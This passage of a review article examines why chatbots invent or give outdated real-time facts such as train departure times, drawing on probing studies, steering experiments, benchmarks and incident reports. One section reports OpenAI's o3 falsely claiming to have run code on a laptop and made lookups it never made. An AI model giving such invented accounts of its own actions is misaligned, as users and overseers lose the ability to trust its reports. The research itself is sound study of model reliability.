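The findings on hedges differ because the studies used different judges and looked at different wording. The text reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave lower scores to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", which tells the reader that the answer may be wrong. GPT-4V favoured phrases like "appears to be", which are common in descriptions of photographs. Training a model on either judge's preferences would change how often it hedges but would not teach it when a hedge is warranted.

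### From fixed facts to departure times

A question about live departures is probably easier to recognise as unanswerable than an obscure trivia question, and training data for it would also be easier to label. Wei and colleagues identified questions their model couldn't answer by sampling 256 replies to each question and checking whether any was correct. For a question about the next train to Manchester, a developer could skip the sampling and mark every exact time as unsupported. They would need to mark even correct times this way, because training would otherwise reward lucky guesses.

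The rewards transfer less well because none of them gives extra credit for naming a live source, and neither do When2Call's pairs. Adding half a point to Wei and colleagues' scoring for naming a source that actually has the answer would fix this, provided the bonus applied only to real-time questions. Otherwise the model might start sending users elsewhere for facts it knows.

A model that learns to abstain on one subject may also fail to abstain on another. In one case, training on dated questions nearly eliminated correct abstention on a general reading test. Tsvilodub and colleagues' test set includes *AbstentionBench* questions with outdated answers, but they don't report those results separately. Their judge also follows almost the same instructions as *AbstentionBench*'s, so it could count an invented time with a disclaimer as an abstention.

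Results from tests where the model has retrieved documents are more relevant to a chatbot that can use a rail app. When Wei and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B such documents, training with their reward cut wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8% and raised correct ones from 37.7% to 44.4%. The model therefore hadn't simply learned to abstain, and abstaining would be a fault in a chatbot that can read the departure board.

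## Evidence from inside the model

Training can make a model state more often that it lacks data, and reasoning models sometimes express uncertainty in their reasoning but omit it from the final answer. A model without live data may therefore already have an internal signal that a departure time needs an outside source, yet still reply "14:37". If so, preference training would only need to change how the reply depends on that signal, not create it. Researchers look for such signals in a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing text.

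### Reading the question before the reply

The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. For an activation h, the probe computes

P(needs an outside source) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Researchers fit both to labelled questions and then test the probe on new ones. A probe this simple can't compute much by itself, so high accuracy suggests that the activations already contain the distinction in an easily readable form.

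Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes on 1,600 queries and tested them on 920 others, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each query had three labels: whether it needed an external source, whether it needed processing such as arithmetic, and whether it asked for a change in the world, such as a booking. For example, a question about Cristiano Ronaldo's current club needs an external source, while a question about which element has the symbol Fe does not. The probes used activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model began its reply.

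On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe correctly predicted whether a query needed an external source 97.3% of the time. When the model was given the definitions and four labelled examples and asked to classify the same queries in words, it was right 78.8% of the time.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Probe | Model asked in words | Best classifier using only the query's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| External source, main test | 97.3% | 78.8% | Not reported |
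| All three labels, main test | 94.0% | 68.0% | 86.0% |
| External source, misleading cues | 72.7% | Not reported | 64.9% |
| All three labels, misleading cues | 60.5% | Not reported | 38.6% |

The other models showed the same gap. Across all four models, the probes got all three labels right for 93–95% of queries, while the models' written answers got all three right for 54–69%.

The external-source label depends on the kind of question, not on whether a particular model can answer it. Obscure trivia from SimpleQA is labeled as needing no external source, although an 8B model would get much of it wrong. This hardly matters for departure times, because those questions always need live data.

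### Hidden knowledge or better training

The comparison is uneven because the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled queries, while the models had seen only four examples. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each query, with no access to a language model, beat Llama's worded answers by 18 points (last column of the table). Labelled examples alone could therefore account for about two-thirds of the 26-point gap on all three labels. The remaining eight points are better evidence that Llama's activations contain information the text classifier missed.

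*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) reports a similar result for questions whose answers change over time. A small classifier trained to identify these questions did better than general models, including GPT-4.1, that were asked for a yes or no. A classifier can therefore outperform a model's own description of a question without access to the model's activations.

The test with misleading cues checks whether a probe only reacts to words like "current". In one query, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the question is how many cables it lists. The answer is in the prompt, so the query needs no outside source. On the 77 queries with misleading cues about the source, Llama's probe got 56 right and the best text classifier got 50, which is a small difference on so few queries. The probe's lead was much larger when all three labels had to be right.

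Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information when they reply or choose a tool.

### Outdated answers and invented ones

A single signal for "needs an outside source" wouldn't distinguish an outdated detail, such as an old 15-minute interval, from an invented one, such as 14:37. Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) found in *MuLan* that models represent changeable facts differently from fixed ones. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a fact had changed since a model's cutoff, using dated records of heads of government, sports coaches, company owners and chairs of organisations.

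Across six models, the probe scored a changed fact above an unchanged one 80–93% of the time. Methods based on the model's confidence or consistency did so 49–56% of the time, which is close to chance.

A model can't have learned about an event that its training data don't cover, so the probe must rely on other information, which may include that a term of office was about to end or that a post often gets a new holder. A formula using only how often each fact had changed before the cutoff scored 71%, against 91% for the probe on the same questions. Published cutoffs are also approximate, so some models may have seen a few of the changes.

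Another probe separated outdated answers (names of people who had once held the post) from invented ones (names that matched nobody in the records), with a score of 89–99%. But Elbadry and colleagues took the activations at the first word of the answer, when the model had already begun to name someone, so the probe may have partly detected the name itself. It also couldn't have flagged an invented answer before the model started to give it.

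To test whether such information affects replies, they removed a related direction from the activations, much as Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction from reward models. None of Llama 2's 300 test answers changed, and fewer than 10% changed in two other models. The probe for changed facts had learned a different direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether models use the probe's direction.

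Some signals that can be read from a model's activations also affect its behaviour. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), changing activations along a direction associated with unanswerable questions changed how often models abstained. The questions were about a passage in the prompt, so the model only had to detect that the passage lacked the answer.

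### A direction for sounding unsure

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a similar direction in the models that write replies. They used the same averaging method to compare questions that a model answered with strong expressions of doubt to questions it answered confidently. Adding this direction, r, to the activations made the model's wording less certain, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

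They then used the direction to match the wording to the model's consistency:

new activation = h + α × r

The strength α is the model's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty its wording expresses, with a minimum of zero and a fixed maximum. The researchers estimated uncertainty about the answer from how much the meanings of sampled replies varied. On a scale from 0 to 1, if the model's uncertainty about the answer is 0.9 and its wording expresses an uncertainty of 0.1, α is 0.8, unless the maximum is lower. The researchers applied the change only when a detector flagged a likely hallucination.

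These are the averages over three sets of short factual questions:

| Model | Confident wrong answers, before → after | Refusals, before → after | Correct answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

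Shifting the activations along the uncertainty direction reduced confident errors by about 30% on average, in relative terms. Shifting them in a random direction also helped, but less. On one question set, Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors fell from 40.2% to 26.2% with the uncertainty direction and to 35.2% with a random one.

For the train question, this method should work best when the model gives a different minute each time. It would do little about an outdated interval that the model repeats in every sample. Making the wording less certain might only change "14:37" to "maybe 14:37".

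A model's numerical statement of confidence can also be less reliable than a probe on its activations. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) covers questions about future events, which, like real-time questions, can't be settled from old text. When the forecasting model stated a confidence of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time. The calibration error was 0.093 for its stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe.

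### When a familiar name suppresses a refusal

Probes can show that information is present in a model, and tracing how the model's parts affect one another can suggest why a reply doesn't use it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's activity into patterns called features, which correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which features strengthened or weakened others.

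The researchers found that Claude declined to answer by default because a group of "can't answer" features was active for any question unless something suppressed it. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed this group, and Claude named his sport. For Michael Batkin, an unknown name, the "can't answer" features stayed active and Claude declined. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude quite consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

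The same thing can happen without any interference when the model recognises a name but has learned little else about the person. The familiar name can still suppress the refusal, and the model then invents a plausible answer.

This suggests a possible explanation for invented train times. "Manchester" is a very familiar name, and the model may have learned a lot about its stations and services. That familiarity could suppress a refusal even though the model hasn't learned when the next train leaves. None of these studies tested this. A first test would be to ask the model for the next train to Manchester and the next train to a made-up town. If familiarity is the cause, the model should invent a time more often for Manchester.

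Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Its account also doesn't identify which training stage created the default refusal or the features that suppress it.

### Acting on a stated limit

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested the link between judgement and action without looking at activations. They gave 18 models 1,076 tasks, of which 310 depended entirely on outside tools and 398, such as translation, needed none. In one setting, the model listed the tools it would need without carrying out the task, and in the other it could use tools freely. The score was the number of tools that appeared in both the model's set and the correct set, divided by the number that appeared in either.

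| Model | Tasks needing tools: listed | Tasks needing tools: used | Tasks needing no tools: listed | Tasks needing no tools: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.6% | 81.5% | 94.2% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.0% | 93.9% | 68.1% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 98.9% | 92.6% | 29.2% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 98.7% | 57.3% | 8.0% | 45.5% |

On tasks that needed tools, the models listed the tools almost perfectly, but some used them far less reliably. DeepSeek R1 scored 98.6% for listing the tools and 55.9% for using them.

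However, a model can get a high listing score by listing tools whether or not a task needs them. Qwen3-235B listed at least one tool for 92% of the tasks that needed none, so its near-perfect score on tasks that did need tools may just reflect this habit. GPT-5 gives much better evidence of a gap between judgement and action, because it listed tools when a task needed them and usually listed none when a task didn't. The scores for tool use also fall when a model calls an extra or wrong tool, so GPT-5's 81.5% doesn't mean that it invented answers to the other 18.5% of tasks.

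In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a probe to influence whether models called tools. They first made each model answer without tools, and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. Across six models, a probe applied to the model's activations on the prompt had an 89–96% chance of scoring a task that needed a tool above one that didn't. Depending on the probe's output, software then began the model's reply with either "I need to use a tool for this question" or a sentence about solving it directly.

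This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points. Asking models to reason in words about whether to call a tool worked much worse. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described a plan to call a tool without making a valid call. The tasks included invented people and events but no real-time questions, and the models' main fault was calling tools too often. A developer could try opening a reply with "I need live data for this question", but a model without tools might still make up a time after it.

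### Comparing probes across training stages

The models in these experiments had already been through post-training, so the results can't show that preference training caused the gap between activations and replies. Comparing checkpoints from before and after DPO could help. Suppose a model invents more departure times after DPO. If a probe for "needs live data" is as accurate as before, DPO probably changed how the reply depends on that signal. If the probe is less accurate, DPO may have weakened the signal itself. Researchers should train a new probe at each checkpoint, because training can move information to a different direction without removing it.

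No such comparison appears to exist for real-time questions, but some exist for other properties. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a probe trained on a base model to distinguish true statements from false ones also worked well on post-trained versions. On statements about cities, a probe trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was 95.9% accurate on the Instruct version, slightly better than a probe trained on the Instruct version itself.

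Removing the Instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only cut them to 95%. Post-training had therefore changed how the model refused much more than how it represented truth. However, the study's SFT model was Tülu 3 and its Instruct model was Meta's, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. Refusing to explain how to make explosives may also work differently from admitting that the model can't see live departures.

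The clearest figures for each training stage come from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which studies information already given in the prompt. In OLMo 2 7B, probe accuracy rose from 78.7% in the base model to 95.3% after SFT, then levelled off through DPO and RLVR. The model's failures to recall the information also fell mostly after SFT, from 194 in 400 to 58, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR.

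*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) also found that truth probes made fewer errors in OLMo 3 after post-training than in the base model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined models' internal signal that they are being tested, and found almost the same probe direction after SFT and after DPO. Post-training strengthened that signal more than it strengthened the link between the signal and what the model wrote. If a signal for missing live data behaved similarly, it would survive DPO, and preference training would help or harm mainly by changing how the model used the signal.

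It evidently takes little training to change how a model uses an internal signal. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that ten training steps on a single arithmetic question made reasoning models abstain more often, and attributes this to a signal that was already present. To test this for departure times, researchers could strengthen and remove the live-data signal in the checkpoints before and after DPO, then count how often each version invents a time.

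## Observations of chatbots and agents in use

Commercial chatbots are harder to study than the models in controlled experiments because there are more steps between the question and the answer. Software may decide whether a question needs a web search, a search engine picks the pages, and a model trained in several ways writes the answer. Outsiders usually see only the answer, so if it is invented or outdated, they may not know which part of the product caused the error.

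### The decision to search

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. When *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it hours later, the chatbot replied, "That didn't happen." *Wired* called such answers expected behaviour, because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024.

The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, disputes that explanation in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). When its researchers gave ChatGPT the same prompt on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff was probably the same both times. The Tow Center attributes the problem to how chatbots decide whether to search. Live search takes computing power and slows replies, so chatbots use automatic routing to choose which questions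 get it, and the companies don't disclose how the routing works.

The argument is convincing about the cutoff but less so about the routing. It rests on one repeated prompt, and nobody outside OpenAI could see what the software did the first time. A search that returned nothing useful would have looked the same to the user.

Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also denied Maduro's capture. A company spokesperson told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on it. The reply described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", which was true but out of date. It also suggested that any reports of a capture probably came from misinformation, which was closer to an invention because the system didn't have that day's news and so had no basis for judging the reports.

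For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. A correct page on the web doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In a separate analysis, Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had published articles about those claims.

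Searching more often can also replace honest refusals with wrong answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of replies to news prompts in August 2024 and 35% a year later. It links the rise to live search, which came with fewer refusals. NewsGuard tests whether chatbots repeat falsehoods already in circulation, so these rates don't apply to ordinary questions. But a chatbot that used to say it couldn't see live train departures might similarly now find an old timetable and quote a time from it.

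### Answers checked against live websites

RT-QA, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, comes closest to testing the train question with live access. It has 320 questions in Chinese on 12 subjects, including weather, finance and transport. For each question, a program opens an official website and extracts the correct answer while the agent works on its own answer. One question is whether Beijing's National Centre for the Performing Arts has any performances tomorrow. The program found none on 31 October 2025 and three a day later.

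The researchers tested eight models over six days in January 2026, giving each the exact time, a search engine and a tool for reading web pages.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 46.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 45.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.7% |

Even the best agent got more than half the questions wrong. Newer models have replaced several of those tested, and the agents used the researchers' own software instead of the developers' apps. The page-reading tool may also have caused some of the errors by missing content on interactive sites that the answer programs could reach.

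The researchers sorted more than 7,000 failed attempts by cause. Poor searching or reading accounted for 45% and confusion about dates for 20%. Another 15% were hallucinations, which often followed a failed search. The eight models averaged 40% accuracy, so if the sorted failures were typical, about 9% of all answers were hallucinations. In those cases, the agent could have said it hadn't found the answer.

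Changing the prompt nearly doubled Qwen3-235B's accuracy without any retraining. With its original prompt, the model answered 16.0% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 24.6% when the prompt put more emphasis on real-time information, to 28.2% with an added rule about converting words like "yesterday" into dates, and to 30.6% with a further warning not to confuse dates found in search results with today's date.

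The evidence that a similar warning helped in a later test is weaker. On the questions most prone to date confusion, agents' accuracy barely rose, from 40.2% without the warning on 15 January to 40.4% with it on 20 January. The researchers also point out that agents went from scoring lower on these questions than on the most complex ones to scoring higher, but this was mainly because accuracy on the complex questions fell from 44.1% to 37.3%.

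### Same-day news

Chatbots did far better on news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six systems, each using its developer's own web search, over two weeks in February. They asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, about that day's BBC reports. They also gave four of the systems questions containing a subtle error, such as crediting a figure to the wrong organisation. A system could pass these by rejecting the false premise or by finding the right fact despite it.

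| System | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct on questions with a false premise | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The multiple-choice format explains part of the gap between these scores and those on RT-QA, because the options include the exact detail and the system only has to recognise it. When Suzgun and colleagues asked one day's questions in both forms, average accuracy was 87% with the options and about 71% without them. News is also easier to find than a live figure, because many outlets repeat the same facts, while a departure time may appear on only one or two websites.

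Turning off web search lowered the systems' accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points on the US and Canadian questions. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day, out of 25 questions. Without search, the systems still chose the right option 51–61% of the time, well above the 20% expected from random guessing. The ordinary questions had no "I don't know" option, so these results can't show how often the systems would have reported that they lacked the news.

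Suzgun and colleagues attributed 39% of errors with search on to failing to find a useful page and 33% to using a source on the right topic with different details. In one case, a BBC Hindi article gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English-language sources gave 10–12%. A chatbot that answered from the English sources was wrong about the article but hadn't invented anything, though its figure would look the same to a user as an invented one.

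Across the six systems, there was no clear relationship between citing sources and being right. GPT-5 cited at least one web page in 98% of its replies but ranked fifth for accuracy.

Travellers' everyday questions are often based on something that may not be true. Someone who asks "What time does the festival start tomorrow?" assumes that there is a festival tomorrow. In the false-premise test, GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time, and its accuracy was close to the 17% expected from guessing among six options. However, the test used only 100 questions per system, and the researchers designed them to mislead.

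Journalists also found frequent problems in longer, open-ended answers. They reviewed more than 3,000 replies about the news for the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, and a fifth had major accuracy problems. That category combines invented and outdated information, so the figure doesn't show how common either one was.

### When an earlier lookup goes out of date

An agent can also find the right answer and then keep using it after it is out of date. For example, it might check the departure board at 14:30 and tell the user that the next train is at 14:37. If the user asks again at 15:10, the earlier result is still in the conversation, so the agent may repeat 14:37 without checking the board again.

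Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested 18 models on this kind of decision. They built 1,864 conversations, covering everything from published regulations to stock markets, and gave each one a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged each version and said whether the agent should call a tool again or answer from what it already had. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which the judges were confident and scored the models with

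alignment = ½ × (share of necessary tool calls made + share of unnecessary tool calls avoided)

For example, an agent that calls the tool in 90% of the cases that need it and in 70% of those that don't scores ½ × (90% + 30%), or 60%. Choosing at random would score 50%.

Without timestamps on the messages, the models couldn't tell how much time had passed, and the best one scored just over 55%. Even with timestamps, no model scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often when they had timestamps, whether or not the information they were checking had gone out of date. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the number of messages as a sign of elapsed time.

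The models often didn't use the clock even when they had one. When Qwen3 models reasoned before acting, fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts contained a timestamp.

A general reminder in the prompt to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped some advanced reasoning models, including o3 and o4-mini, but did little for most others. Training small open models on the human judgements with direct preference optimization (DPO) produced large gains on new scenarios.

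This is one of the few experiments in which preference training rewarded checking a live source again when the old result had expired. The training also rewarded answering directly when nothing was likely to have changed, which should discourage needless lookups. However, Cheng and colleagues didn't compare DPO with SFT on the same examples, and all the models they trained had 8 billion weights or fewer. They also scored only the decision to call a tool, so a model could pass by attempting a call and still invent a departure time if the call failed.

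### Lookups that never happened

Some models have claimed to check things they had no way of checking. In 2025 the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. According to a summary on the developer site SegmentFault, o3 often described actions it hadn't taken, such as running code, and also made up the time. In one exchange, it claimed to have run code outside ChatGPT on a 2021 MacBook Pro and copied the numbers into its reply. It also gave the laptop's memory and operating system. Transluce found similar behaviour in o1 and o3-mini.

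Inventing a train time is worse when the chatbot also falsely claims to have looked it up. If it says, "I've just checked the operator's website, and the next train is at 14:37," the user has less reason to look at the departure board. The user can't tell from the wording that the claim is false, but a log of the model's tool calls would show that no lookup took place.

These tests can't show which stage of training caused the behaviour, and three explanations fit the examples. OpenAI says it trained its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on their reasoning, so rewards for solving problems might have encouraged o3 to claim whatever work a good answer would have required. Raters might also have preferred answers that seemed well checked. Or the model might have imitated people on programming forums, who often describe running code on their own laptops.

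OpenAI's published figures for o3 show why a hallucination rate needs an abstention rate beside it. Willison (2025) reproduces the company's results on PersonQA, its internal test of facts about people:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI said that o3 gets more right and more wrong because it makes more claims overall. If the accuracy and hallucination percentages are both shares of all the questions, o1 gave neither a right answer nor a hallucination on 37% of them, compared with 8% for o3. The newer model would then have answered more questions correctly but abstained much less. This reading is uncertain because, as Willison points out, OpenAI had shared few details of the test. The results are also dated, since OpenAI has replaced all three models.

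### A ropeway, a tide and a savings account

In *AI is sending people to places that don't exist*, the travel blogger Dana Yao describes using ChatGPT to plan a sunset hike on Mount Misen in Japan with her husband. They set off at 15:00, as ChatGPT had suggested. It had also told them that the last ropeway down left at 17:30, but the ropeway had already closed when they were ready to descend, leaving them stranded. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists the trip as earlier in 2025, without an exact date.

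It isn't clear whether 17:30 was invented or outdated. Closing times can change with the season, so the model could have learned a time that was correct in another month or year. An investigator would need the old timetables, the full conversation and a record of whether ChatGPT had searched the web to tell which it was. Either way, the couple had no warning that the time might be wrong, and people tend to rely on plain statements almost as much as on ones that express confidence.

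The BBC's *Planning a festive swim?* (2025) reports that the coastguard rescued two people from Sully Island, off south Wales, after ChatGPT gave them the wrong tide times. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency warned people not to rely on AI tools when planning outdoor activities.

Tide times are an unusual real-time question because experts can calculate them long in advance. A model with the right table and today's date could answer without live data. But high tide usually comes about 50 minutes later each day, so a time from another date would soon be badly wrong. The model could also easily have pointed to a better source, since one swimmer quoted in Futurism's *Tidal Hallucinations* remarked that tide times are still printed on paper.

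The consumer organisation Which? found both invented and outdated information in a single test of chatbots' advice. When it asked for the best savings rates on the market, ChatGPT named a product that didn't exist, and Copilot quoted inaccurate rates. When it asked about tracing a lost pension, ChatGPT recommended the Pensions Advisory Service, which had closed.

Such cases continued in 2026. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania* (2026) reports that thousands of people travelled to the village of Jurilovca for a festival that ChatGPT and other systems had confirmed, although nobody had organised it that year. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so the number of visitors may be unreliable. If the festival had taken place in earlier years, the systems could have relied on old web pages rather than invented the details.

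Reports like these give little evidence of how often chatbots make such mistakes, because journalists rarely write about travellers who caught the last ropeway or were referred by the chatbot to the operator's website. The reports also seldom identify the exact model, so nobody can repeat the conversation on an earlier version to check whether the fault was new.

### What developers promise and instruct

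Developers publicly describe their search features in broad terms. According to the CJR article, OpenAI tells customers that ChatGPT decides whether to search based on the question. Perplexity advertises live content from the web, and Anthropic says that its search tool lets Claude access information from after its knowledge cutoff. The Tow Center argues that a company making such promises should treat a failure to search on a simple news question as a defect, instead of expecting users to anticipate it.

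Published system prompts can include specific rules, such as Anthropic's on outdated information and unsupported figures. But Suzgun and colleagues could quote default system prompts for only two of the five leading systems they compared, Grok and Claude. For the other three, an outsider who sees an invented time can't tell whether the model failed to follow a rule against guessing or never received one.

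In RT-QA, specific instructions about dates nearly doubled Qwen3-235B's accuracy, whereas the general reminder about elapsed time that Cheng and colleagues tried had almost no effect. A rule such as "Never give a departure time unless a tool returned it in the last minute" may therefore help much more than "Be careful with current information."

### Why product behaviour doesn't isolate preference training

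Suppose a chatbot invents fewer train times after an update. The overall rate depends on how often it searches and on what it does in each case:

rate of inventions = s × (rate after a search) + (1 − s) × (rate without a search)

The overall rate of invented details in a chatbot's answers can fall even if preference training makes the problem worse, because an update may also make the chatbot search more often. Suppose that before an update, a chatbot searches for 80% of questions about train times. It invents a time in 5% of the answers with a search and 30% of those without one, so the overall rate is 10%. The update raises the share of questions with a search to 95%, while new preference training doubles the rate without a search to 60%. If the rate with a search stays at 5%, the overall rate falls to 7.8%. Someone watching the product would see an improvement, although the preference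 training had made the chatbot more likely to invent a time when it had no live data.

Other parts of a product can affect results at least as much as a training stage. Grok 4 lost 46 points without web search, and Qwen3-235B gained almost 15 points from a better prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2's score on RT-QA rose from 30.1% to 41.6% between one day and the next, which the researchers attribute to variation in the search engine's results. By comparison, DPO raised Tülu 3's abstention recall by ten points.

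Comparing products from different companies has the same problem, because they differ in training data, search engines, prompts and agreements with publishers. The search rate can also depend on preference training as well as software, because the model itself may decide when to search. Preference training changed that decision in the small models that Cheng and colleagues trained.

A developer could separate the effect of preference training from those of the system prompt and search by testing the checkpoints from before and after that training in the same product. Both would need the same system prompt, questions and saved search results. The developer would log every search and repeat the test with search turned off. Outside researchers can run a similar test on open models, but they would have to build the search system themselves, and a commercial chatbot might behave differently.
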